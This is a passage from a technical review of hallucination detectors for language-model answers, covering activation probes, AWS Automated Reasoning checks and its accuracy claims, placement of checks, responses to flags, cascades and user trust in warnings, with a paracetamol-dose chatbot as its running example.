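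This conflicts with PARALLAX less than it seems to. Zeng and colleagues claim that HalluGuard beats other detectors, which could be true even if every detector, including HalluGuard, were weak. Hussain and Kantarcioglu didn't test HalluGuard, and their six datasets contain no maths, where Zeng and colleagues attribute 98% of errors to faulty reasoning. Both papers do use TruthfulQA, where wording can reveal the answer if the prompt contains it. Testing whether HalluGuard's lead is real would require freely generated answers, a word-overlap score for comparison, and a reliable judge instead of ROUGE.

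### Does the model know when it is wrong?

Azaria and Mitchell's title suggests that a model's internal state "knows" when a statement is false. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes their idea as a form of "self-awareness", in which activations contain information about whether an answer is correct even when the model gives a wrong one. As a case for probes, the argument runs as follows:

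1. A model's activations differ between true and false statements.
2. The difference reflects truth itself, not something that often goes with it, such as familiarity.
3. The difference stays similar across subjects and kinds of text.
4. So a probe trained on some labelled statements can find errors in others without outside evidence.

There is good evidence that a model's activations differ when it makes errors. Obeso and colleagues' probes detected errors in real answers from several models, including answers to medical questions from a dataset the probes hadn't been trained on. Wording and imperfect labels may inflate the scores but are unlikely to explain all of these results.

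The evidence that the difference reflects truth is much weaker. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of true and false statements and concluded that the models' representations of truth rely on "superficial resemblance". *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Cheang, Chan and colleagues whose title states that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". If so, a probe could fail to distinguish a well-learned falsehood from a fact.

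Results on new kinds of text are mixed. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost less than 0.05 in AUROC when trained on long answers and tested on short ones, but about 0.10 when trained on short answers and tested on long ones. DRIFT often performed no better than chance on a new dataset.

If models mostly make things up when a subject is unfamiliar, a probe can catch many errors by detecting unfamiliarity, without having to recognise truth. This reasoning works well for invented citations and obscure biographies. Semantic entropy relies on a similar assumption, that a model's answers vary when it is guessing. But neither method reliably catches a common myth or a wrong dose that the model has learned from many websites.

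A developer can therefore search for evidence or withhold the answer when the score is high, but shouldn't skip other checks just because it is low.

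## Checking answers against rules written in logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test whether an answer follows from a set of rules, rather than giving it a support score. If the answer does follow, the service returns a proof that another program can verify. The service suits subjects with explicit rules, such as mortgage approval, employee benefits or the maximum dose of a drug. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released it in August 2025, and customers can combine it with the company's contextual grounding check.

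### From a leaflet to a proof

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* and AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describe a process with four main steps:

1. The developer uploads a document, and a language model turns it into variables and rules. A variable can be a number, a yes-or-no fact or a choice from a fixed list.
2. A person tests and corrects the rules. The service shows which sentences of the document support each rule and generates scenarios for the person to mark as possible or impossible.
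3. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the exchange into premises (facts about the situation) and claims, using only the policy's variables.
4. A solver compares the translation with the rules. A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that there are none.

The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. If there is none, the claim follows from the rules and premises. The solver also looks for a case in which they hold and the claim is true. If there is none, the claim contradicts them. If both cases exist, the rules and premises neither prove nor disprove the claim.

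Suppose the pharmacy's policy has one variable, `total_mg_24h`, for the paracetamol an adult takes in 24 hours, and one rule:

total_mg_24h ≤ 4000

The chatbot's sentence "Do not exceed 8 g in 24 hours" permits a total of 8 g, so the language models should translate it as total_mg_24h = 8000. No number is both 8,000 and at most 4,000, so the solver reports a contradiction. The date when paracetamol first went on sale doesn't match any variable, so the service doesn't check it.

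Solvers are also good at combining conditions. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), the Amazon paper about the service, gives the example of a park with several discounts. A pensioner with $35.40 asks if that is enough for a low-season ticket, and a chatbot says no. The obvious calculation gives a price of $35.75, and two Claude models acting as judges approved the chatbot's answer. The solver found that buying $15 of park credit for $9 reduces the senior discount but brings the total down to $35.34.

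### The seven results

AWS recommends writing most rules in an if-then form, and the simple paracetamol rule shows why. If a customer writes "I took 8 g yesterday, what should I do?", the premise contradicts the rule, so the service reports a real overdose as impossible. A developer can avoid this by adding variables for whether a dose is allowed and whether the customer takes other products that contain paracetamol:

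```
If total_mg_24h > 4000, then not dose_allowed
If takes_other_paracetamol, then not dose_allowed
If total_mg_24h ≤ 4000 and not takes_other_paracetamol,
   then dose_allowed
```

The table shows the result each example should produce under these rules.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and premises | "If you take nothing else containing paracetamol, you can have 4 g in 24 hours" |
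| INVALID | The claim contradicts them | "You can have 8 g in 24 hours" |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim is true in some cases and false in others | "You can have 4 g in 24 hours" |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the rules or each other | "I take no other paracetamol, only a cold remedy that contains it" |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models disagree about the meaning | "Take no more than eight" (tablets or grams?) |
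| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the logic is too much to process | A very long answer with many connected claims |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text doesn't fit the variables | "On sale in Britain since 1956" |

The SATISFIABLE result can reveal an omission, which most detectors that check claims can't do. The solver returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Here, the second scenario would involve a customer who also takes a cold remedy, a risk the chatbot's answer didn't warn about. This works only if the policy has a rule about other products.

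An answer's overall result is the worst of its individual findings, but AWS's ranking of results from worst to best omits NO_TRANSLATIONS and TOO_COMPLEX, so a developer needs to check for those separately.

### What the service doesn't check

AWS lists several limits:

- The service supports only US English.
- It doesn't support streaming, so it has to wait for the complete answer.
- It reports findings but doesn't block anything. The developer's software has to decide whether to show, rewrite or withhold the answer.
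- It doesn't detect off-topic answers or malicious instructions hidden in a prompt.
- A VALID result covers only what the policy's variables capture.

The last limit is the most dangerous. In AWS's example, a student says "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might mark this as valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. Similarly, if the pharmacy's policy has no variable for liver disease, the service could mark "You can have 4 g a day even with liver disease, if you take no other paracetamol" as valid. It would probably list the words about liver disease as untranslated, which AWS advises developers to treat as a warning.

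With the misprinted leaflet, the service could even prove that 8 g is allowed, unless someone corrected the rule.

### The claim of 99% accuracy

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) repeats the figure. Neither announcement explains what AWS counted or which data it used. The closest match is in Bayless and colleagues' paper, which came out three months later and reports 99.2% "soundness":

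soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

This is different from the share of correct answers that the service recognises, which the paper calls recall. Recall was only 15.6%.

The test used 522 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. In a revised version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues expanded it to 563 pairs and ran each three times, making 1,689 decisions:

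| | Approved as VALID | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

Soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%, but a detector that rejected every answer would score 100%. The service caught 98% of the wrong answers but approved only 15% of the correct ones. Its overall accuracy was 42%, and its balanced accuracy was 57%.

Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If it is wrong 1% of the time, approving everything it writes gives a soundness of 99%. The share of approvals that were wrong is more useful to someone reading an approved answer. In this test, that share was 10 of 179, or about 5.6%. It would fall to about 1.3% if only 10% of the answers were wrong and the service's error rates stayed the same.

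An and colleagues defend their measure by saying that customers running large services want to know how often requests will lead to wrong approvals. They acknowledge that the measure rewards a system for refusing to approve answers, and they also report recall. That is reasonable in a research paper, but AWS's announcements give only the more favourable figure. A buyer could easily take "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean that the service recognises nearly all correct answers, but in this test it failed to approve 85% of them.

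Other detectors approved far more correct answers in the same test, but also more wrong ones:

| Detector | Soundness | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Judge model, three verdicts must agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% |
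| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 21.1% | 86.3% |

Compared with the three-verdict judge, Amazon's strictest setting approved 20 fewer wrong answers and 197 fewer correct ones. That is about 10 extra false alarms for each miss avoided, or about 44 if only 10% of answers are wrong. Those false alarms are worth accepting to catch a lethal dose, provided the pharmacy has a way to deal with the rejected answers.

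These results may not carry over to a real chatbot. The correct answers came from human annotators, but An and colleagues made most of the wrong ones mechanically by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory answers. They acknowledge that these may not resemble the errors language models make. The test also used rules that nobody had corrected by hand, so a carefully reviewed policy might do better.

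### Errors in translation

The main objection to this approach is that the solver's proof is about formulas, so it applies to the sentence the customer reads only if the language models translated both the document and the answer into logic correctly. AWS acknowledges that the translation can contain mistakes.

A language model could translate "Do not exceed 8 g in 24 hours" literally, as total_mg_24h ≤ 8000. This claim follows from the simple paracetamol rule, because any number that is at most 4,000 is also at most 8,000, so the solver would prove the lethal advice VALID. The translation is faithful to the words but doesn't capture the permission they give to take up to 8 g. The three if-then rules are safer, because the literal translation wouldn't follow from them.

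People can find errors in the rules before customers use the chatbot. Bayless and colleagues tested this on Ryanair's refund policy. The automatic translation into logic had missed exceptions that appear later in the document, so the service rejected a correct answer about a passenger who was denied boarding. After several hours of corrections, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong answers, down from 2. These results are encouraging, but 18 wrong answers are too few to rule out that the service would approve about 15% of wrong answers, and the team had used some of the test questions while making the corrections.

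Nobody can review the translation of every answer, so the service compares several translations. Its confidence score is the share of language models whose translations support the same reading. When agreement falls below the developer's threshold, the service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS with two competing readings and a scenario in which they differ. In An and colleagues' test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 4.8% to 1.8% but nearly halved the share of correct answers approved. The requirement also contributes to an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct translation, since all three models might translate the 8 g sentence literally.

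Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose another check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* and evaluate it on Texas transport and wildlife laws. A language model translates a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then a program tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. This can expose a condition lost in translation. It probably wouldn't help with the 8 g sentence, because the literal formula would come back unchanged.

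Some failures come from a lack of suitable variables. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reports that translation is much more reliable when the language model must use a controlled vocabulary, as Amazon's service requires. But the vocabulary has to be complete. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which describes a system that translates requirements into a logic for sequences of events, reports that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to formalising driving law. The researchers also removed 48% of the data in existing translation benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so published accuracy figures for such translators deserve some caution.

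### Safe autoformalization

In *Safe Autoformalization*, AWS researchers Acar and Goldweber (2026) propose a method that doesn't need a perfect translation into logic. It aims for a formula at least as strict as the original statement, so that an imperfect translation should reject some acceptable cases instead of allowing dangerous ones.

1. A language model writes several candidate formulas.
2. A solver arranges them from strict to loose.
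3. Starting from a strict candidate that satisfies the statement, a language model considers the next looser one and decides whether the extra cases it allows still satisfy the statement.
4. The search moves to looser formulas until the answer is no.

For the pharmacy, a strict condition for an allowed dose might be "at most 4,000 mg from all products", and a looser one "at most eight of these tablets". The looser condition also allows eight tablets plus a cold remedy containing paracetamol, which the leaflet forbids, so the search should keep the strict condition. A mistaken "yes" to a looser condition can let a dangerous case through, while a mistaken "no" only makes the rule stricter than necessary.

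In 20 cases that experts reviewed, the method never chose an unsafe formula. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in 25% of cases, and having a language model pick the most consistent one did so in 10%. Acar and Goldweber also tried their method without the ordering, asking the same language model about each formula as a whole. This version chose an unsafe formula in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%, which suggests that the improvement comes from the small comparisons.

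The researchers proved that the method is safe if the language model never gives a mistaken "yes", and a computer checked the proof. But real models make that mistake. Among 152 further statements, they confirmed three unsafe choices, and there may be more because they inspected only the cases that a judge model flagged. All the tests concerned security rules for Amazon's cloud, so the method's performance on chatbot answers is unknown.

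### VERAFI in finance

In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) used Amazon's service to turn accounting and regulatory requirements into more than 80 rules for a system that answers financial questions. They tested the system on questions about four companies' filings, including Boeing's and AMD's, and used a judge model to grade the answers.

| System | Factually correct |
|---|---|
| Document search only | 52.4% |
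| With a calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
| With those tools and the rules | 94.7% |

VERAFI ("Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence") puts the rules in the language model's prompt as guidance, and the model can ignore or misapply them. Despite the name, no solver checks the answers, so VERAFI provides no evidence about the accuracy of Automated Reasoning checks.

Most of the improvement came from the tools. The rules added 4.3 percentage points, and that gain is uncertain because the test may have been tiny. The paper doesn't report the number of questions, but each search method's success rate at finding a relevant document is a multiple of 1/21. If there were only 21 questions, the gain from the rules amounts to about one more correct answer.

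## Where the check runs and what happens after a flag

A flag is useful only if it arrives before the reader acts on the answer and if the system responds to it sensibly. Both depend on how the developer designs the system around the detector.

### Four places to run a check

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot how many paracetamol tablets they can take. A search program retrieves the leaflet, the model writes an answer, the system displays it, and a log stores the conversation. The developer can run a check at any of these four steps.

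| What the system checks | Delay for the customer | What the check can still prevent | Can the answer appear word by word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | One check before the first word | An answer based on the wrong leaflet | Yes |
| Text during writing | A wait for each piece, or none if the text appears first | Errors in later pieces, and in the current one if the check comes first | Partly |
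| Finished answer | The time to write and check all of it | Any error the detector catches | No |
| Logged conversations | None | The same error for later customers | Yes |

A check on the documents could detect that the search returned a children's leaflet for an adult, but it can't detect the false 8 g limit because the model hasn't written it yet.

Checking the finished answer is the safest option, and it is the default in OpenAI's Guardrails library, according to the company's *Streaming vs Blocking*. However, users wait longer to see any text. In a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o reported in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, the first word appeared after an average of 0.5 seconds with streaming and 3.7 seconds without it. A slow detector adds to the delay, and OpenAI's hallucination check alone takes about 7 seconds.

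NVIDIA's toolkit can check an answer while it is being written. According to *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, it collects text into chunks of 200 tokens and checks each chunk together with the last 50 tokens of the previous one, in case a sentence runs across both. By default, the customer receives each chunk before the check runs. The paracetamol answer has fewer than 50 tokens, so the customer would have all of it, including the 8 g limit, before the detector started. A developer can make the check run first, but a short answer then appears all at once, as it would without streaming. Smaller chunks reduce the wait but give the detector less context, and NVIDIA suggests 200 to 256 tokens for hallucination checks.

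Once the text is on the screen, the system can only retract it. Portkey sells software that passes requests between applications and language models. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* explains that the software checks a streamed answer after it is complete and sends the results as an extra message. The software doesn't retry or block anything, so the developer has to write code that replaces the text, and the customer may have closed the chat by then.

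Checks on logs come too late to protect the first customer who gets a wrong answer, but they can use slow, expensive detectors. They can also reveal a misprinted leaflet or measure how often the chatbot is wrong. A pharmacy could combine these options by holding back answers about doses until a check finishes and streaming everything else.

### Seven responses to a flag

The table shows what each response would do if the detector flagged the 8 g sentence.

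| Response | What the system does | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Withholds the answer and shows a fixed message | "I don't know the answer to that" (NVIDIA's default) |
| Delete | Removes the flagged sentence and shows the rest | A dosing schedule with no daily limit |
| Rewrite | Changes only the flagged text to match the source | The schedule and a limit of eight tablets |
| Regenerate with feedback | Tells the model what was wrong and has it write a new answer | A new answer, which needs its own check |
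| Decline | States what it can't confirm and where to find it | "I can't confirm the daily limit. Check the leaflet or ask the pharmacist." |
| Mark | Shows the answer with a warning on the flagged passage | The 8 g limit with a warning |
| Send to a person | Holds the answer until a pharmacist has corrected it | A correct answer, but later |

Deleting a flagged daily limit leaves the most dangerous gap, because the schedule alone allows 6 g a day. Mistakenly flagging and deleting the correct limit of 4 g would leave the same gap.

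Sending the answer to a pharmacist is safest, since a pharmacist would probably also notice the missing warning about other products. When no pharmacist is available, the system could show the leaflet's dosing section, which includes both the limit and the warning. Declining to answer is nearly as safe if the customer has the leaflet. Rewriting the answer fixes the limit but doesn't restore the warning.

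Some systems use a score to decide what happens next. Kamelhar's GSAR sends out a report unchanged if it scores 0.80 or more. From 0.65 to 0.80, a model rewrites the summary, which takes one extra call. Below 0.65, the system gathers new evidence, which typically costs 10 to 100 times as much as a rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, it stops and labels the report "degraded".

These tiers save money, but they work poorly for the paracetamol answer. It scores at most 0.5, so the system would search for new evidence even though the leaflet already contains the right limit. A long answer with one lethal dose among many supported claims could score above 0.80 and reach the user unchanged.

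### Microsoft's automatic correction

Microsoft added a correction feature to its groundedness check in September 2024, and it is still a preview. The company's announcement, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), describes the process:

1. The service scans the answer and marks the passages that the source documents don't support.
2. If the developer has turned on explanations, a language model gives a reason for each flag.
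3. The service sends a language model a new request to compare the flagged sentence with the source.
4. If the sentence has nothing to do with the source, the service may delete it. Otherwise, the model rewrites it to match.
5. The user receives the corrected text without having seen the original.

With the correct leaflet, this should work well on the paracetamol answer. The model would change 8 g to eight tablets or 4 g, and the service might delete the harmless date.

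The feature does harm when the source is wrong. If the leaflet has a misprinted limit of 8 g and the chatbot writes the correct 4 g, the service will probably change it to 8 g. In one of Microsoft's examples, a summary calls a patient Kevin, the source calls her Jane, and the service changes the name to Jane. If the search had retrieved another patient's notes, the same step would put the wrong name on a medical record. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, but the reader of a corrected answer can't tell whether they have.

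Deletion can also remove good advice. Suppose the pharmacy's only source is a short label with no warning about other products, and the chatbot adds the warning from its training. The warning is true and could prevent an overdose, but the service may delete it because it is ungrounded.

The announcement gives no error rates. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that, in the best cases, 0.1% to 1% of the targeted inconsistencies remain after correction. These figures measure agreement with the source, so the change from 4 g to 8 g would count as a success.

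*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) provides the best measurement of a correction system. The system checks each claim against European cardiology guidelines and corrects the ones it rejects. An audit found 284 real hallucinations in the first drafts. After correction, 32 final answers, or 1.7% of the total, contained a real error. The first figure counts hallucinations and the second counts answers, so they can't be compared exactly, but the improvement is clearly large.

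However, only 45% to 51% of the claims the detector rejected were real hallucinations, so about half of the corrections were unnecessary. The wording of most rejected claims shifted a threshold or the group of patients a rule covers, and such shifts are hard to judge even with the guideline at hand. Experts also found that 95% of the claims the detector accepted were clinically correct. If the other 5% were wrong, many errors are probably missing from the count of 32.

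### Cheap checks first

In a cascade, a cheap detector checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to a slower judge. The average cost is

cost per answer = cheap check + share passed on × expensive check

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested Perplexity's Decider, a cheap decision model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a general model, on 2,675 real answers from RAGTruth.

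| | Decider | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Ungrounded answers missed | 31.5% | 5.9% |
| Grounded answers flagged | 3.2% | 28.8% |
| Cost per 1,000 answers | $0.03 | $4.10 |
| Average time | 0.3 seconds | 2.0 seconds |

If Decider passes its least confident 20% to Sol, checking 1,000 answers costs $0.03 + 0.2 × $4.10 = $0.85. 80% of customers wait 0.3 seconds, and the other 20% wait about 2.3 seconds. If 10% of answers mention a dose and the system also sends all of those to Sol, the cost rises to about $1.18.

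A cascade improves accuracy only if the cheap detector is less confident when it is wrong. Do Rosario and Atef found that using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to recheck worked no better than choosing at random. Liu and colleagues had more success with cascades made only of decision models, starting with the most accurate. On the RAGTruth answers, their cascade reached 84.6%, and cascades for two kinds of factual error also matched or beat Sol. All three cost about 1% to 3% as much as Sol. For contradictions within an answer, the best cascade never went past its first model and did worse than Sol.

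If a system escalates only low-confidence decisions, confident mistakes never reach the second judge. In Liu and colleagues' tests, most of the decision models made 10% to 30% of their errors with at least 90% confidence. If that range holds for Decider's misses on RAGTruth, a system that escalated everything below 90% confidence would still pass roughly 3 to 9 of every 100 ungrounded answers without a second check. Those could include a wrong dose, so it's safer to escalate by topic as well as by confidence.

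For dangerous topics, saving money is a poor reason to use a cascade, since checking with Sol costs less than half a cent per answer. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) studied cascades that answer questions rather than check answers. It found that a large model alone generally does better once a mistake costs more than $0.10, although a cascade with an unusual pairing of models remained better at much higher costs.

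Speed is a better reason to use a cascade, but the slowest cases improve little. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) measured cascades on grading tasks. With OpenAI's models, the cascade cut the median time from 3.4 to 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% of cases still took at least 10.5 seconds, compared with 11.2 for the large model alone.

### When the checker fails

A system fails open if it shows the answer when the check breaks, and fails closed if it withholds the answer. OpenAI's hallucination check fails open when the judge's reply is malformed, while NVIDIA's toolkit fails closed when a judge runs out of space before giving a verdict.

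Failing open lowers the sensitivity of the whole system. If a detector catches 90% of errors but 5% of checks fail at random, the system catches only 85.5%. Timeouts can cause this many failures. At least 5% of OpenAI's checks with the default model take 43 seconds or longer, so even a 40-second limit would cut off at least that share.

When the check fails to run, the right response depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A chatbot can reasonably show an unchecked answer about opening hours. For a question about a dose, it should show the leaflet's own text or refer the customer to the pharmacist. The log should record either answer as "not checked" instead of "passed", and the system should alert the developer if failures become common. Otherwise, the developer can't tell from the log whether the detector has stopped working or the chatbot has stopped making mistakes.

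### Whether readers notice warnings

Flagging a doubtful passage works only if readers respond to the flag. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people each read one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong labetalol answer gave five times the correct starting dose. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage.

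The signs of confidence had little effect. The average accuracy rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence, and confidence level explained less than 1% of the variation. It shifted ratings by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong, so a misplaced "high confidence" label would make a wrong dose slightly more believable. The study did not measure whether anyone would have taken the drug.

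Participants in Warren and colleagues' interviews also disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while one assumed that a confident chatbot had already "double-checked", so the label would lead that person to check less.

General warnings seem to do even less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found the weakest and most mixed results for notices that an AI may be wrong. In one study, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as much with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. NVIDIA's default warning, which says the previous answer may not be accurate, is this kind of notice. A warning may not protect the company either. The review cites a tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even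 though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

Specific warnings look more promising. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), readers who saw warnings tailored to the answer were the most accurate of three groups, scoring 89% on text with minor hallucinations and 81% on text with serious ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, and suggested highlighting these automatically. For the paracetamol answer, showing "The leaflet gives a limit of 8 tablets (4 g)" next to the false sentence would probably work better than showing "low confidence".

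But explanations can mislead people when the detector is wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had people judge claims with ChatGPT's help. When its explanation was right, they were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% without help. When it was wrong, they were correct only 35%, compared with 49% without help.

Many studies measure trust, which can be misleading. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested four ways of handling doubtful content with 148 people. They trusted answers more when the doubtful content was removed or made vaguer than when it was highlighted. A paracetamol answer that omits the daily limit might therefore seem more trustworthy, although it is still dangerous. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred and trusted answers with every phrase coloured by its factuality score, and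 found them easier to check. Easier checking is useful, but it doesn't prove that people caught more errors.

Ideally, scores would lower trust in bad answers and raise it in good ones. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reports a similar pattern, with trust falling among people who had first rated an answer as accurate and rising among those who had doubted it. However, people who give extreme first ratings tend to give more moderate ones the second time anyway, so the scores may not have caused all of the change.

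### Whether unmarked text gains too much trust

If a system marks some sentences as doubtful, readers may assume that it has verified the rest. The clearest evidence for this "implied truth effect" comes from experiments on news headlines. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes how warnings on some false headlines made unmarked false headlines seem more accurate.

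The method in *HoT* (2025) highlights the facts in an AI-generated answer that come from the question, which may lead people to accept wrong answers. The researchers had a judge model rate its confidence in each highlight. It rated 79% of the highlights in correct answers "high", but also 73% of those in incorrect answers, so the ratings would give readers little help.

Unmarked text deserves some extra trust. In the hypothetical check of 1,000 claims near the start, 10% of all claims were wrong, but only 2.4% of those that passed. But readers may treat 2.4% as zero, or assume that the check also covered omissions. Marking sentences as "matches the leaflet", "contradicts the leaflet" or "not checked" would make these mistakes less likely than marking only the doubtful ones.

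### Checks on an agent's actions

When an agent acts through tool calls, the check has to run before the call, because there may be no reader to warn. A tool call is a structured request to other software, and a false value in it takes effect as soon as the software receives it. If a customer asks the pharmacy's agent to reorder paracetamol without saying how much, and the agent fills in 100 tablets, the order goes through before anyone sees the number.

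In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (August 2026), Vijayvargiya and Lokesh detect such invented values by adding a small trained component to the model that writes the tool call. The component reads the model's activations and generates a short verdict, such as "ungrounded: date" when an agent books a flight for a day the user never mentioned. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, its AUROC was 0.966 on familiar tasks and 0.925 on unfamiliar tasks and tools. It adds less than 10 milliseconds per call. Semantic entropy scored only 0.639 on the familiar tasks, because the model tends to invent the same plausible value every time.

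The results with a second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, were less encouraging, with an AUROC of 0.926 on familiar tasks but only 0.649 on unfamiliar ones. Even with Qwen, the detector caught just 38.7% of invented values when allowed to block 1% of good calls. Like a probe, it needs access to the model's activations. It checks only whether the user supplied a value, so if the customer mistypes 10 tablets as 100, it would probably let the order through.

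The same study compared two error messages that the agent could receive after a flag. A general message raised the share of correct values in completed calls from 50% to 66%, but the agent completed less of what users had asked for. A message that named the invented value raised the share to 70% with almost no loss of completed work. The agent recovered from 37% of blocks with the specific message and 24% with the general one. Most blocked tasks still failed, so an agent that handles medicines should ask the customer to confirm the quantity before it places an order.

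## How accurate the detectors are on real outputs

A detector can be right about most answers and still raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous mistakes are rare. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are dangerously wrong, and a detector catches 80 of the 100. The number of other answers it flags depends on its specificity:

| Specificity | Dangerous answers flagged | Other answers flagged | Total flags | Precision |
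|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 | 3.9% |
| 99% | 80 | 99 | 179 | 45% |

A pharmacist who reviewed every flag would read about 26 answers for each dangerous one at 80% specificity, and about two at 99%. In both cases, 20 of the 100 dangerous answers would reach customers. Catching all 100 would hardly reduce the number she reads per dangerous answer, since precision at 80% specificity would rise only to 4.8%.

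The general formula is

precision = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and b is the base rate.

The share of answers containing unsupported claims varies widely between models. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives figures for six models from 2023 that answered everyday questions from web passages. GPT-4 wrote something unsupported in 4.4% of its answers and Llama-2-7B in 51.2%. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on both would have a precision of 16% on GPT-4's answers and 81% on Llama's. A developer who switches to a better chatbot should therefore expect a larger share of the detector's flags to be false alarms, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

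### Constructed errors and real ones

Constructed errors can make a detector look much better than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports tests of the same detectors on constructed errors and on errors models made while trying to answer correctly. In the HaluEval dataset, GPT-3.5 was told to write wrong answers. In RAGTruth and the team's own dataset, TRIVIA+, models tried to answer correctly and people labelled the results. A version of Mistral 7B trained as a detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+.

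F1 exaggerates part of this gap because it depends on the base rate. Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, and it can be calculated from the precision, sensitivity and accuracy in the paper:

| Detector | HaluEval (constructed) | RAGTruth questions (real) | TRIVIA+ (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
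| Mistral 7B, trained on each dataset | 99.6% | 81% | 74% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 59% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 82% | 83% | 77% |

The trained detector scored 19 points lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, while the judge's score did not drop. The judge's F1 did fall from 0.83 to 0.62, but only because a smaller share of the RAGTruth answers were wrong. Tests on constructed errors therefore seem to overstate the accuracy of some detectors far more than others.

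A likely reason is that a trained detector can learn the style of text written to be false. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by similarity, HaluEval's errors formed their own cluster, while the real errors were mixed in with the correct answers. PARALLAX reports a high word-overlap score for HaluEval, which also supports this explanation. A judge model that only follows instructions has not been trained to recognize this style.

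TRIVIA+ isn't a random sample of ordinary output either. To find more errors, the team kept questions where a commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The errors are real, but this selection partly explains the 35% base rate.

### How much the labellers disagree

Tests on real output need people to decide which answers are wrong, and people often disagree. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds. Afterwards, each annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators gave the same label, that label was right 89% of the time. The team then collected up to six labels per sentence.

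Labelling with a language model is cheaper but can favour detectors that make the same mistakes as that model. A commercial model's labels matched the human labels on only 75% of TRIVIA+. A judge model given a few examples had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against the commercial model's labels.

Specialists also disagree with each other. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, experts who checked facts in AI-written summaries of cancer research had agreement scores ranging from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement.

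### VeriFact on hospital records

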